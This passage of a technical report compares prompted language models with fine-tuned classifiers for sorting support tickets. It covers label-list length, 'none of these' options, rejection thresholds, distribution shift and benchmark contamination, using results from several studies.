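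The chosen questions could be shorter than the originals. Šuppa and Kopčan first gave Jev almost 1,700 characters of instructions from the annotation guidelines for labelling the order of two events in a news story. One search replaced them with brief instructions and a plain sentence for each label, which raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4. On 6 of the 13 tasks, the chosen questions included labelled examples similar to the input, so those prompts were few-shot.

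The researchers compared this approach with two kinds of fine-tuning. One trained an encoder, a relatively small model that reads the whole text and outputs a category through an added layer. They used RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have about 355 and 434 million parameters. The other trained Qwen3.8 27B, an open language model, with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

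W′ = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale, and B and A are narrow matrices. In this experiment, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W were 5,000 by 5,000, it would contain 25 million numbers, but B and A together would contain only 160,000.

| Approach | Labels used | Typical cost to build | Median gap closed | Tasks where it reached the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, label scores adjusted | 400 | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
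| Jev, optimised questions | 500 plus validation | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 500 plus validation | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B with LoRA | 500 plus validation | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

LoRA was the most accurate method, beating the optimised questions by an average of 3.7 points. It was significantly better on 6 of the 13 tasks and significantly worse on none. Each task had only one LoRA run, but the lead is fairly consistent.

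The difference between the optimised questions and the encoder is much less certain. The encoder did very badly on one task because its training was unstable. When Šuppa and Kopčan left that task out, the two approaches had equivalent average scores, within a margin of two points. The choice between them therefore depends more on convenience. The search took about 11 minutes and doesn't require the company to have its own graphics processor, while either form of fine-tuning requires suitable hardware and training code.

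In total, "500 plus validation" means between 876 and 1,500 labels for each approach, because the validation sets contained another 376 to 1,000 examples. The company's 1,000 tickets would cover the smaller amount but leave few for a final test. When the researchers kept the optimised questions and refitted only the regression with 100 labels, Jev still closed 61% of the gap. However, the search had already used the larger set to find those questions, so this doesn't show that 100 labels would be enough from the start.

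While developing their search on eight of the 13 tasks, Šuppa and Kopčan looked at the test results, which could make the search look better than it is. They therefore ran the finished version on the other five tasks, chosen by a fixed rule. The median was again 72%, with a range from 33% to 106%, so the result doesn't seem to come from overfitting to the original eight.

The optimised questions also raised the average scores of models other than Jev by 15 to 22 points. When Qwen3.8 27B answered these questions through ordinary label probabilities, its median score was only 1.7 points below that of Clef, which Cloudflare built from the same model. This fits the earlier finding that a typed readout adds little accuracy by itself.

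### Sentiment favours prompts, genre favours training

If annotation conventions cause most of the gap, prompted models should do best on categories that people understand similarly everywhere. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, which compared nine prompted language models with existing fine-tuned classifiers on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages, including Croatian and Slovenian.

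In classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most of the language models matched or beat a classifier trained on 13,000 hand-labelled sentences. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small DeepSeek model consistently did worse. But a classifier trained on only 1,772 labelled texts in English and Slovenian clearly beat the language models at identifying the genre (such as news, promotion or instruction) of South Slavic web pages.

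The genre result comes from only 80 texts per language, and the researchers removed many ambiguous pages from those sets. The English genre set was a random sample of web pages, which made it harder. Across all tasks, the fine-tuned classifiers had an average rank of 2.8 among the ten systems in South Slavic languages, but only 4.7 in English. GPT-5 had the best overall average rank, 2.3, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4o and 3.2 for the fine-tuned classifiers.

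The fine-tuned classifiers also beat most of the language models on topics, but they hadn't learned from human labels. For parliamentary speeches, GPT-4o had labelled about 30,000 training texts without seeing any solved examples. A much smaller model trained on those labels could then classify the speeches in 0.02 seconds each, compared with 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most of the language models and 5.5 for GPT-5. The company could train a small model on its unlabelled tickets in the same way, although that model would also learn the large one's mistakes.

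The language models' macro-F1 on comparable parliamentary texts was lower in the South Slavic languages than in English, by 2 to 7 points for sentiment and 3 to 10 points for topics.

Two studies from 2026 also found that trained models are more accurate on specialised categories. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* tested three fine-tuned models and several zero-shot ones on the same 2,000 texts. ConfliBERT, a small model (110 million parameters) for texts about political conflict, was 79.7% accurate, and the weakest fine-tuned model was 72.9% accurate. The best zero-shot model, a version of Gemini Flash, reached 65.9%. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, which used Reddit replies to misinformation, fine-tuning beat every zero-shot set-up, mainly because the zero-shot models were poor at recognising replies that expressed belief in the false claim.

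### How close do stronger models come?

BANKING77 shows most clearly how accuracy rises with better models, because several recent studies used it. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a score for Jev. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports results for trained classifiers, as does *DeepOpen* (2026), which fine-tuned an open decision model.

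| Classifier | Labelled examples of the task | Accuracy on BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, label names only | None | 68.8% |
| Jev | None | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 86.0% |
| Trained classifier on text embeddings (Rafe and Das) | Yes | 93.7% |
| Fine-tuned decision model (*DeepOpen*) | Yes | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 large (Rafe and Das) | Yes | 95.0% |

The studies used different prompts, and the *DeepOpen* figure is the best of three training runs, so differences of about a point mean little. But GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly three times as many errors as the fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The dataset has about 10,000 training examples, or roughly 130 per category, which is more than many companies have.

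The gap is smaller on CLINC150 when every request fits one of the 150 categories. Jev was 92.1% accurate on those requests without any examples, and four trained models combined in *DeepOpen* reached 98.0%. Jev scored 96.4% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which leaves little for training to improve.

OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, and none of these comparisons includes the most capable of them. Those models may well narrow the gap on BANKING77. A stronger model still can't reliably follow a labelling convention that is missing from both its prompt and its training data, although its training data may have included a public test set.

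### Why are long label lists harder?

Prompts often do worse on long label lists, such as BANKING77's. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, Jev reached a median of 87% of the published score on tasks with at most ten labels, but 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. It did not replace the published method on any of the five test sets with over 300 labels.

Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Haystack to Needle* that a long list of labels spreads a model's attention over too many options. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next step of the calculation, and they sum to one, so adding labels may leave less weight for those that matter. Earlier experiments on option order found that models also tend to favour certain positions in a list.

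Accuracy depends on more than the number of labels. Jev was 12 points more accurate on CLINC150's 150 categories than on BANKING77's 77, and it beat the published method on a task with 53 scientific subjects. Those subjects have familiar names, while many of BANKING77's categories overlap. Long lists often contain overlapping labels like these, or specialised codes for which a model has only the name.

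Splitting the decision into stages doesn't necessarily help. Šuppa and Kopčan tried this with the 1,154 codes for medical-device problems, asking Jev first about broad groups and then about the codes within them. Its macro-F1 was still 32.9, compared with 54.0 for the trained method.

### Shortening the list with unlabelled texts

Vandemoortele and colleagues developed label space reduction, which shortens the list separately for each input. It needs a collection of unlabelled texts:

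1. A language model labels every text from the full list.
2. The software trains a small classifier to predict those labels from embeddings of the texts.
3. The small classifier ranks the labels for each text, and the software removes the unlikely ones.
4. The language model chooses again from the shorter, ranked list, and the process repeats.

A label stays on the list if its probability is at least a chosen fraction p of the top label's:

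keep y if P(y | x) ≥ p × (highest label probability for x)

For example, with p = 0.2 and a top probability of 0.50, every label with a probability of at least 0.10 stays. A text might therefore keep one label if it is easy for the small classifier and several if it is difficult. The software also keeps the language model's latest choice. After 15 rounds, the most common answer becomes the final label.

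One study tested four language models on seven datasets with 11 to 102 categories. When the models chose from shortened lists averaging about two labels, macro-F1 rose by an average of 7.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On BANKING77, Llama improved from 67.0 to 79.9 and Claude from 78.9 to 81.6. Stronger models generally gained less, probably because they already handled long lists better.

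Taking a vote over 15 ordinary answers raised Llama's average by only 1.6 points, so voting explains little of the improvement. Most of it came from ranking the labels. When the software reordered the labels but kept the full list, Llama gained 5.5 points, almost four-fifths of the largest gain. The reordering moved likely labels near the top, which may have helped because Llama tends to choose labels there.

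The method can fail on rare categories. If the small classifier leaves the right label off the list, the language model can't choose it in that round, and the label may never return to the list. The method also works less well on new texts. On a dataset of encyclopedia topics, the small classifier used alone, without further calls to the language model, beat the ordinary prompt by 14.7 points on texts it had trained on but trailed it by 3.4 points on texts it hadn't. When the language model chose from the classifier's shortlist for the new texts, it beat the ordinary prompt by 6.5 points. Each experiment ran only once.

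### Retrieving knowledge about the labels

Wu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a collection of texts. They use an expensive model once to write notes about the labels, then give a cheap model only the notes relevant to each input. GPT-5.6 Sol uses the label list and a short task description to write a definition and some search keywords for each label, plus rules for telling apart easily confused labels, such as two kinds of failed payment.

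When a query arrives, the software ranks the labels in two ways, by how close their definitions are in meaning to the query and by how well their names and keywords match its words. It then combines the ranks:

score(y) = 1 / (c + meaning rank) + λ / (c + keyword rank)

The constant c reduces the advantage of a single first place, and λ sets the weight of the keywords. With c = 60 and λ = 1, a label ranked first for meaning and fourth for keywords scores 0.0320, while a label ranked second for both scores 0.0323. The cheap model receives the 15 best labels with their definitions and up to five rules for distinguishing between them.

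The right label was among the 15 for 97.2% of BANKING77 queries, which sets a ceiling on the final accuracy. A shorter list would have lowered that ceiling considerably, since the top three contained the right label only 74.7% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of two small models on BANKING77:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 4B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 label names | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| All label names with descriptions | 73.0% | 65.9% |
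| One labelled example per category | 74.8% | 71.6% |
| Labelled examples similar to the query | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| 15 labels with definitions | 77.1% | 67.8% |
| 15 labels with definitions and up to five rules | 77.5% | 73.4% |

The complete method used no labelled examples, but it beat prompts that included them on this dataset. For Qwen, nearly all of the gain came from the definitions and the shorter list. Ministral gained another 5.7 points from the rules. The choice of rules also mattered. With five random rules, Qwen scored 76.7%, slightly less than with no rules. The method came first on all four of the study's datasets with Qwen and on three with Ministral.

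When GPT-5.6 Sol classified the BANKING77 queries itself, it was still 8.6 points more accurate than Qwen. However, that cost $4.11 per 1,000 queries, compared with 6 cents for Qwen after a one-off $3.40 for the notes. At those prices, the retrieval method becomes cheaper after about 840 queries.

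## What happens when none of the listed labels fits?

The best a classifier can do with an out-of-scope message, such as the question about whether the software company is hiring, is assign none of the listed labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, distinguishes this problem from that of a text that belongs to a listed category but comes from an unfamiliar source. Whether a model can withhold a label depends first on what the prompt and the readout allow.

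### What the model can express

The company can set up the choice in three ways:

- **A closed label set** contains only the three queues. If the software also masks other outputs or rescales the label probabilities, the result can show only which queue fits least badly.
- **A "none of these" option** adds a fourth label. The model can now reject the three queues, but "none" competes with them like any other label and wins only if it scores highest.
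- **An instruction to decline** leaves the list alone and tells the model what to write if nothing on it fits. A CLINC150 prompt in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), for example, tells the model to answer "oos", for "out of scope".

Instructing a model to decline when no label fits can't work if the software blocks that answer. With constrained decoding or a typed decision model, the company has to add "oos" to the permitted outputs, which amounts to adding a "none" option to the label set.

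A model that writes free text can decline without being told how, by writing something that isn't on the list. *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification* (2023) counted every answer that named no listed intent as out of scope. This method is simple, but it treats a badly formatted answer as a rejection. If the model wrote "payments" for the ticket about the March payment, the company would treat a billing ticket as out of scope.

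### The KNOW-NO experiment

Most classification tests include the right answer among the options, so they can't show whether a model would notice if it were missing. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (Xu et al., 2024) introduced the KNOW-NO benchmark to test this. It uses 1,000 queries from BANKING77, 1,000 multiple-choice questions about children's stories from MCTest, and 1,049 questions about which of four equations fills a gap in a research paper.

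The researchers asked each question with the right answer on the list, then removed that answer and tried three prompts. One added "none-of-them" as an option, one told the model to reply "none-of-them" if no option was correct, and one gave no hint. They ran every version three times with the options in different orders. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Task and respondent | Right answer listed | Removed, "none" as an option | Removed, "none" in the instruction | Removed, no hint |
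|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest, GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| MCTest, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| MCTest, people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| BANKING77, GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| BANKING77, Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

On the children's stories, the two models did almost as well as people when the right answer was listed, but much worse when it was missing. On BANKING77, they almost always chose one of the 76 labels left after the right one was removed. The human scores come from four people who answered 25 questions for each prompt, so differences of a few points between those scores mean little.

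For the prompt without a hint, the researchers read the replies themselves and accepted either a statement that nothing fitted or a correct answer that wasn't on the list. A parser would have misinterpreted some of these replies. In one example, the right answer was "Rick" and the remaining options were "A. Bob", "B. James" and "C. Stephanie". One kind of reply was "C. Rick", which a parser that reads only the letter would record as Stephanie.

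Xu and colleagues propose a score called OmniAccuracy, which gives equal weight to both situations:

OmniAccuracy = ½ × (accuracy with the right answer + average accuracy without it)

GPT-4o scored 83.0 on MCTest, where people scored 97.7, and 36.3 on BANKING77. Giving valid and out-of-scope inputs equal weight suits a benchmark, but few companies receive as many out-of-scope tickets as valid ones.

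### Is the neighbouring label wrong?

The BANKING77 result is less clear than the MCTest result, because removing a label doesn't always leave a query without a reasonable answer. If "failed top-up" were removed, for example, a bank employee might well use "reverted top-up", but the scoring counts this as an error. Also, even when the right label was available, GPT-4o chose a different one for about 31% of the queries, so removing the right label gave it no new reason to reject the list in those cases.

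In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) had language models invent categories for a collection of texts. The first version accidentally left out a BANKING77 category, the one for customers who wanted to change a working PIN. A model that checked the list put these customers under the nearest PIN category, but rated its confidence at only 2 or 3 out of 5 and added a note that a category was missing. The forced label alone would not have shown that the model had detected the gap.

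*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) can be used to estimate how much harder it is for a model to recognize that no label fits when the right label has been removed than when there never was one. The researchers gave three models five CLINC150 intents and a "none" option. In one test, they removed the right intent and kept the ones that best matched the query's words. In the other, they used queries that belonged to none of the 150 intents.

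| Model | Rejected when the right label was removed | Rejected when the query was out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Jev | 63.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0% | 67.0% |

All three models' rejection rates were 6 to 22 points lower when the researchers had removed the right label. Near neighbours therefore probably explain part of the BANKING77 result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because a 1.8% rejection rate would be justified only if nearly every query had a defensible second label.

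### When only one answer can be right

Arithmetic avoids the problem of options that nearly fit, because each result is either right or wrong. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) gave Jev problems of the form a + b − c with a list of possible results and a "None" option. Jev chose the right result 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when the right result was missing. A model can therefore be very good at recognising the right option and still fail to reject a list of wrong ones.

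The same weakness appeared in models that could reason before answering. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on questions from the MMLU knowledge test. Scores typically fell by 30–50% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal.

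The losses were smallest in mathematics and largest in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a maths problem and then check whether it is listed, whereas in ethics it has to judge each option. Sorting tickets is more like answering the ethics questions. Jev's result on sums doesn't contradict this explanation, because Jev can't write out a calculation.

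Some of the altered questions may have kept a defensible option, because GPT-4o selected which questions suited the change and agreed with human reviewers on only 72.4% of a sample. People can also find such questions hard. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was correct.

### Newer results on out-of-scope requests

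CLINC150 is closer to the company's situation because it includes genuine out-of-scope queries. Löwe and Silcock had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new list of 151 categories for 5,500 of its queries. GPT-5 mini then sorted each query using only the categories' names and descriptions. The list also contained an "Out of scope" option for a text that is "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit".

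GPT-5 mini rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope queries. These rates are far better than GPT-4o's on BANKING77, but the model, the dataset and the description of the catch-all option all differed, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. The Claude model also wrote the categories after reading samples of the same queries, which may have made the boundaries between categories unusually clear.

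Some of the errors came from wrong labels in the dataset. Its annotators had marked "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although CLINC150 has a weather intent. They had also labeled queries about lost school report cards as reports of lost bank cards. GPT-5 mini's answers to these queries were better than the official labels, so its true error rates are probably a little lower than measured.

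Whether a query is out of scope also depends on the label list. In another run of the same method, the models created categories for general knowledge and household advice, and 711 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries ended up in ordinary categories. These are errors according to the dataset's labels, but many may have been sensible classifications under the new list.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, kept the original 150 intents. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given no solved examples, with a RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled queries, including some marked out of scope. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries and RoBERTa 58.1%, but RoBERTa was more accurate on valid queries, at 96.0% compared with 89.2%. The paper's F1 scores imply that RoBERTa rejected about 11 of the 4,500 valid queries, while Claude rejected about 158.

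The typed models show the same trade-off in a more extreme form. In the benchmark with the removed labels, a word-matching program also chose the 2, 5 or 10 most likely intents for each query before the model saw them, much like the shortlists that help with long label sets. These are the results with the shortest and longest lists:

| Model | Intents listed | Out-of-scope queries rejected | Valid queries rejected |
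|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 2 | 83.0% | 15.2% |
| Laya | 10 | 99.0% | 48.8% |
| Jev | 2 | 84.0% | 3.3% |
| Jev | 10 | 75.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 85.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 63.0% | 2.4% |

Laya caught 99.0% of the out-of-scope queries, the highest rate, but it also rejected almost half of the valid ones. A program that always answered "none" would catch 100% and reject every valid query. Jev and Qwen missed more out-of-scope queries when the list was longer, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to include a label that resembles the query. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) also found, in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, that out-of-scope detection depends on the number of labels and how much each one covers.

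Small models may be very poor at declining when instructed to. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten of them on a different task, turning network operators' requests into technical targets. When the prompt contained only instructions, the models rejected between 0% and 80% of the invalid requests. Adding solved examples with reasoning raised the rejection rate for all ten, but the reasoning also made most of the weaker models reject valid requests, which none of them had done before.

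These experiments did not include the most capable models of late 2026, which may well be better at declining to pick a label. The company would still need to measure both kinds of error on its own tickets.

### How many rejected tickets are valid?

Even a low rate of false rejections can affect a large share of the rejected tickets, because most tickets are valid. Let D be the share of out-of-scope tickets that the classifier rejects, F the share of valid tickets that it rejects, and π the share of all tickets that are out of scope. Then

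valid share of rejections = (1 − π) × F / ((1 − π) × F + π × D)

For GPT-5 mini in the study by Löwe and Silcock, D is 891/1,000, or 89.1%, and F is 96/4,500, or about 2.1%. Suppose the company receives 10,000 tickets, 5% of them out of scope, and its classifier has the same error rates:

| | Rejected | Sent to a team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 446 | 54 | 500 |
| Valid | 203 | 9,297 | 9,500 |
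| Total | 649 | 9,351 | 10,000 |

About 31% of the rejected tickets (203 of 649) are valid. In the test, the share was only about 10%, because 18% of the queries were out of scope. If only 1% of the company's tickets were out of scope, about 70% of the rejected tickets would be valid, even though the classifier would be no worse.

The same calculation changes how the other classifiers compare. If 5% of tickets are out of scope, about 44% of the tickets Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects would be valid, compared with about 7% of those RoBERTa rejects. But RoBERTa would send about 210 of the 500 out-of-scope tickets to one of the teams, while Claude would send only 72.

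What happens to a rejected ticket determines which mistakes matter more. If an employee reads it, 203 false rejections add a few hours of sorting. If the customer gets an automatic reply saying that the company can't help, 203 customers with real problems are left without an answer.

### Adding and describing a catch-all option

TypeSafe recommends adding an "other" or "none of the above" option for Jev. This is the easiest remedy because it adds only one line to the prompt, but the label alone may not be enough. In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024), Ahmed, Piovesan and colleagues had four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, sort sentences into "Security", "Non-Security" and "Undefined". The prompt didn't define "Undefined". Of the 461 sentences that belonged in that category, three of the models each found at most 4%. Falcon found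 20%, but only 21% of its "Undefined" labels were right, about the same as choosing sentences at random.

The company could write "other: the ticket is not about payments, product faults or customer accounts". A concrete description may also reduce the model's tendency to choose options with more specific definitions. The exact wording can affect accuracy too. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases for the catch-all option, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy when that option was correct ranged from 37.6% with "Answer not found" to 49.4% with "None options are correct".

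The definitions of the ordinary labels need as much care. GPT-5 mini rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account" because the closest category covered only customers asking why their account was frozen. The model applied the description correctly, but the description was too narrow. The model also accepted a question it should have rejected, filing one about a card's cashback rate under a category for checking a rewards balance. The company could read a sample of its rejected tickets to find definitions that need widening.

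A catch-all option can lower accuracy on valid inputs by giving the model another way to be wrong. An earlier stage of the typed-model benchmark measured this cost by adding "none" to lists that already contained the right label:

| Dataset | Jev, without "none" | Jev, with "none" | Laya, without "none" | Laya, with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| DBPedia | 99.3% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
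| Emotions in short texts | 51.7% | 45.8% | 51.7% | 33.3% |
| TREC | 92.7% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 26.6% |

Jev lost at most six points, but Laya became almost useless on TREC. The label names there were abbreviations such as "ENTY" and "DESC", and replacing them with neutral names considerably reduced Laya's false rejections. Even with the "none" option reworded to suit the task, Laya still rejected about 91% of valid TREC questions in the later stage of the study.

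Training a model to use "none" can have a similar drawback. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with and without a right answer. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

### Checking the scope first

Before sorting the ticket, the company could instead ask the model, "Is this ticket about payments, product faults or customer accounts?" The model would then only have to decide whether the ticket belongs in any of the three queues, without comparing "none" with each one.

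Jev's arithmetic results suggest that asking a separate true-or-false question about each option can help. When none of the listed results was right, Jev chose "None" for only 7% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the list with true-or-false questions about each result, Jev answered all of them correctly for 99% of those problems. The company could ask Jev one such question per queue and reject the ticket if every answer is low. Queues are less clearly defined than sums, so the gain could be much smaller.

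The check can also use a different model from the classifier. Rodrigues and Vas suggest pairing a fast trained classifier with a language model that looks for out-of-scope requests. This might combine Claude's better detection with RoBERTa's higher accuracy on valid queries, but they didn't test the combination. It would also be slower than RoBERTa alone, since Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds and RoBERTa's was 2.4. Valid tickets that the check rejected would never reach the more accurate classifier.

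Companies with labelled tickets can train a model to detect texts that fit none of the labels. *Beyond the Known* (2024) describes an older approach that fine-tunes a language model on the known intents, then compares its internal representation of each new text with those of the known texts. A text counts as out of scope if its representation is too far from the known ones or in a region where few of them lie.

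A check for a missing label has to be independent of any program that shortens the label list. The typed-model benchmark included a simple check that found the best-matching intent among all 150 and rejected the query if that intent wasn't on the list. When the researchers had removed the right label by hand, the check caught 82.3% of the cases. When the same matching program had chosen the list, it caught none, because the list always included the best match.

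### Setting a threshold

A threshold can make use of the probability outside the label set, which rescaling discards. If S is the sum of the label probabilities before rescaling, the software rejects a ticket when

1 − S > t

where t is a limit the company chooses. A limit of 0.9 would accept the earlier invoice question (0.63) and reject the gift card question (0.9994). This needs no extra call to the model, but it does need raw token probabilities, which typed decision models don't return. It would also reject ordinary tickets if the model tends to start its answers with other words.

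If the list includes a "none" option, the company can instead set a threshold t on the probability of "none". The software then rejects a ticket when that probability is above t, even if another label scores higher. With a threshold chosen on separate practice problems, Jev's rejection rate on the sums rose from 7% to 79%, while its accuracy on problems with a right answer fell only from 99% to 97%. Jev had therefore been giving "None" more probability when the answer was missing, but usually not enough for it to score highest.

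The probability of "none" was a better sign that the right label was missing than a low top probability. On TREC with five options, the typed-model benchmark compared pairs of Jev's answers, one from a list with the right label and one from a list without it. When the right label was missing, the probability of "none" was higher in about 85% of pairs, and the top probability was lower in 63%.

To choose a threshold, the company needs examples of both valid and out-of-scope tickets, so the method now requires some labelling. The researchers used 80 pairs of lists per task, each with one list that included the right label and one that didn't. They chose the threshold that detected the most cases where the right label was missing while rejecting at most 5% of valid inputs. On new AG News texts, Jev detected 82.5% of the cases with a missing label and rejected 3.3% of valid inputs.

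A threshold chosen on one task often failed on another. The threshold of 0.06 chosen for Jev on DBPedia caught 92.2% of the missing labels on the emotion dataset, but it also rejected 69.3% of the valid texts. The threshold chosen on the emotion dataset was 1.00, which no probability can exceed, so it rejected nothing on any task. If the company reuses its ticket sorter for product reviews, it will have to label new examples and choose the threshold again.

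## What happens with unfamiliar subjects, languages and recent data?

A ticket can clearly belong to one of the company's three queues and still be hard to classify, because the model has learned from few texts like it. This differs from the question about job openings, which had no right label at all. The company could meet unfamiliar tickets in four ways:

- A customer uses specialist terms, such as "your deferred revenue doesn't reconcile with our ledger".
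- A customer writes in Efik, a Nigerian language with little text online.
- The company starts sorting transcripts of phone calls as well as typed messages.
- A customer complains about a feature launched after the model's training data ends.

Researchers call such a change distribution shift. Usually the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right label for a given input, described by P(y | x), stays the same. Over time, P(y | x) can change too, so that a label that was right last year is wrong now.

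### Contamination

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar texts, we need a fair score on familiar ones. Public datasets may not provide one, because a model's training data can include them. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish test data contamination, where the training data contains the test examples with their labels, from task contamination, where it contains other labelled examples of the same task. In either case, the result is no longer zero-shot. Training on the texts without their labels doesn't count as task contamination, so a model could have been trained on every film review in SST-2 and the test would still be fair.

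Even a few examples of a task in the training data might raise a model's score on that task. Li and Flanigan found eight examples of the SST-2 task in the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, an early chat model. Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher on SST-2 than LLaMA, the model it was built from. However, it gained 24.2 points on another dataset that had no such examples in the fine-tuning data, so the eight examples may not explain the improvement on SST-2.

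Developers can search their own training data for test items. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of small decision models, treats a test set as unseen only if no training source comes from the same dataset or corpus and fewer than 0.5% of the test items overlap with a training text. An item overlaps if a training text contains at least 80% of its eight-word sequences, or if the two are identical and at least five words long. The study counts only results on unseen sets as evidence that a model generalises. Outsiders can't run this check on a commercial model, so they often compare datasets by release date instead.

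### Datasets from before and after training

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. They checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their developers collected the training data than on datasets released afterwards. The newer datasets didn't seem to be harder in general, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models was unrelated to release year.

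In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the researchers couldn't get the model to produce examples of the task. Only one of the 51 results was significantly better than the baseline, with or without solved examples in the prompt.

Much of this result may reflect weak models rather than the absence of contamination, because more than half of the 51 combinations involved open models that, on average, stayed close to the baseline on older datasets too. A late release date also doesn't guarantee that a test is free of contamination. Before one financial dataset was published, its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models, and OpenAI may have used their inputs for training.

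*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with later models. Its benchmark, TabLens, turns each row of a table, such as a patient's measurements, into text, and the model chooses one of two labels. It includes 24 established datasets and 8 published after October 2024. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table also shows results for TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised model for tables, which received 16 labelled examples per dataset.

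| Model | 24 established datasets | 8 newer datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.689 | 0.657 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.608 | 0.587 | 0.021 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 examples | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 |

The score of a fifth language model, GLM-4.7 Flash, fell from 0.667 to 0.607, but the model is recent enough that its training data could include the newer datasets.

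TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tables, so it had little chance to memorise the established datasets. Its performance still dropped about as much as Qwen3 14B's on the newer datasets. Grushina and colleagues conclude that the newer datasets are probably just harder. Among the models with a clean comparison, only GPT-4o mini had a noticeably larger drop than TabPFN.

Eight datasets are too few to rule out a contamination effect. GPT-4o mini's scores on them ranged from 0.522 for predicting whether callers were satisfied with a health hotline to 0.995 for telling giant stars from dwarf stars. Without the star dataset, the model's average would have been 0.617 instead of 0.664. Given this spread, the 0.067 drop has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the true drop could be zero or twice the measured one.

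The researchers also tested directly for memorisation by asking models to fill in missing cells from datasets they recognised. GPT-4o mini got 53% of the cells right for Adult, a well-known census dataset, compared with 38.5% for guesses based on how common each value was. Most other datasets showed no sign of memorisation. A model may still have learned from articles about a dataset which columns predict the answer, even if it can't reproduce the rows.

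### Specialist subjects

A zero-shot classifier can work well on technical language. In the comparison with published methods, Jev matched a trained classifier on the familiar sentence roles in biomedical abstracts, but fell far behind on specialised codes for medical-device problems.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* found a similar contrast within one dataset about political violence. Without any examples, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95 on bombings, close to the 0.96 of ConfliBERT, the trained specialist model. On attacks of "unknown" type, three zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while two trained models scored 0.61 and 0.65. Models can recognise a bombing from words like "explosion", but they could learn only from labelled examples how sparse a report had to be before the human coders labelled the attack "unknown".

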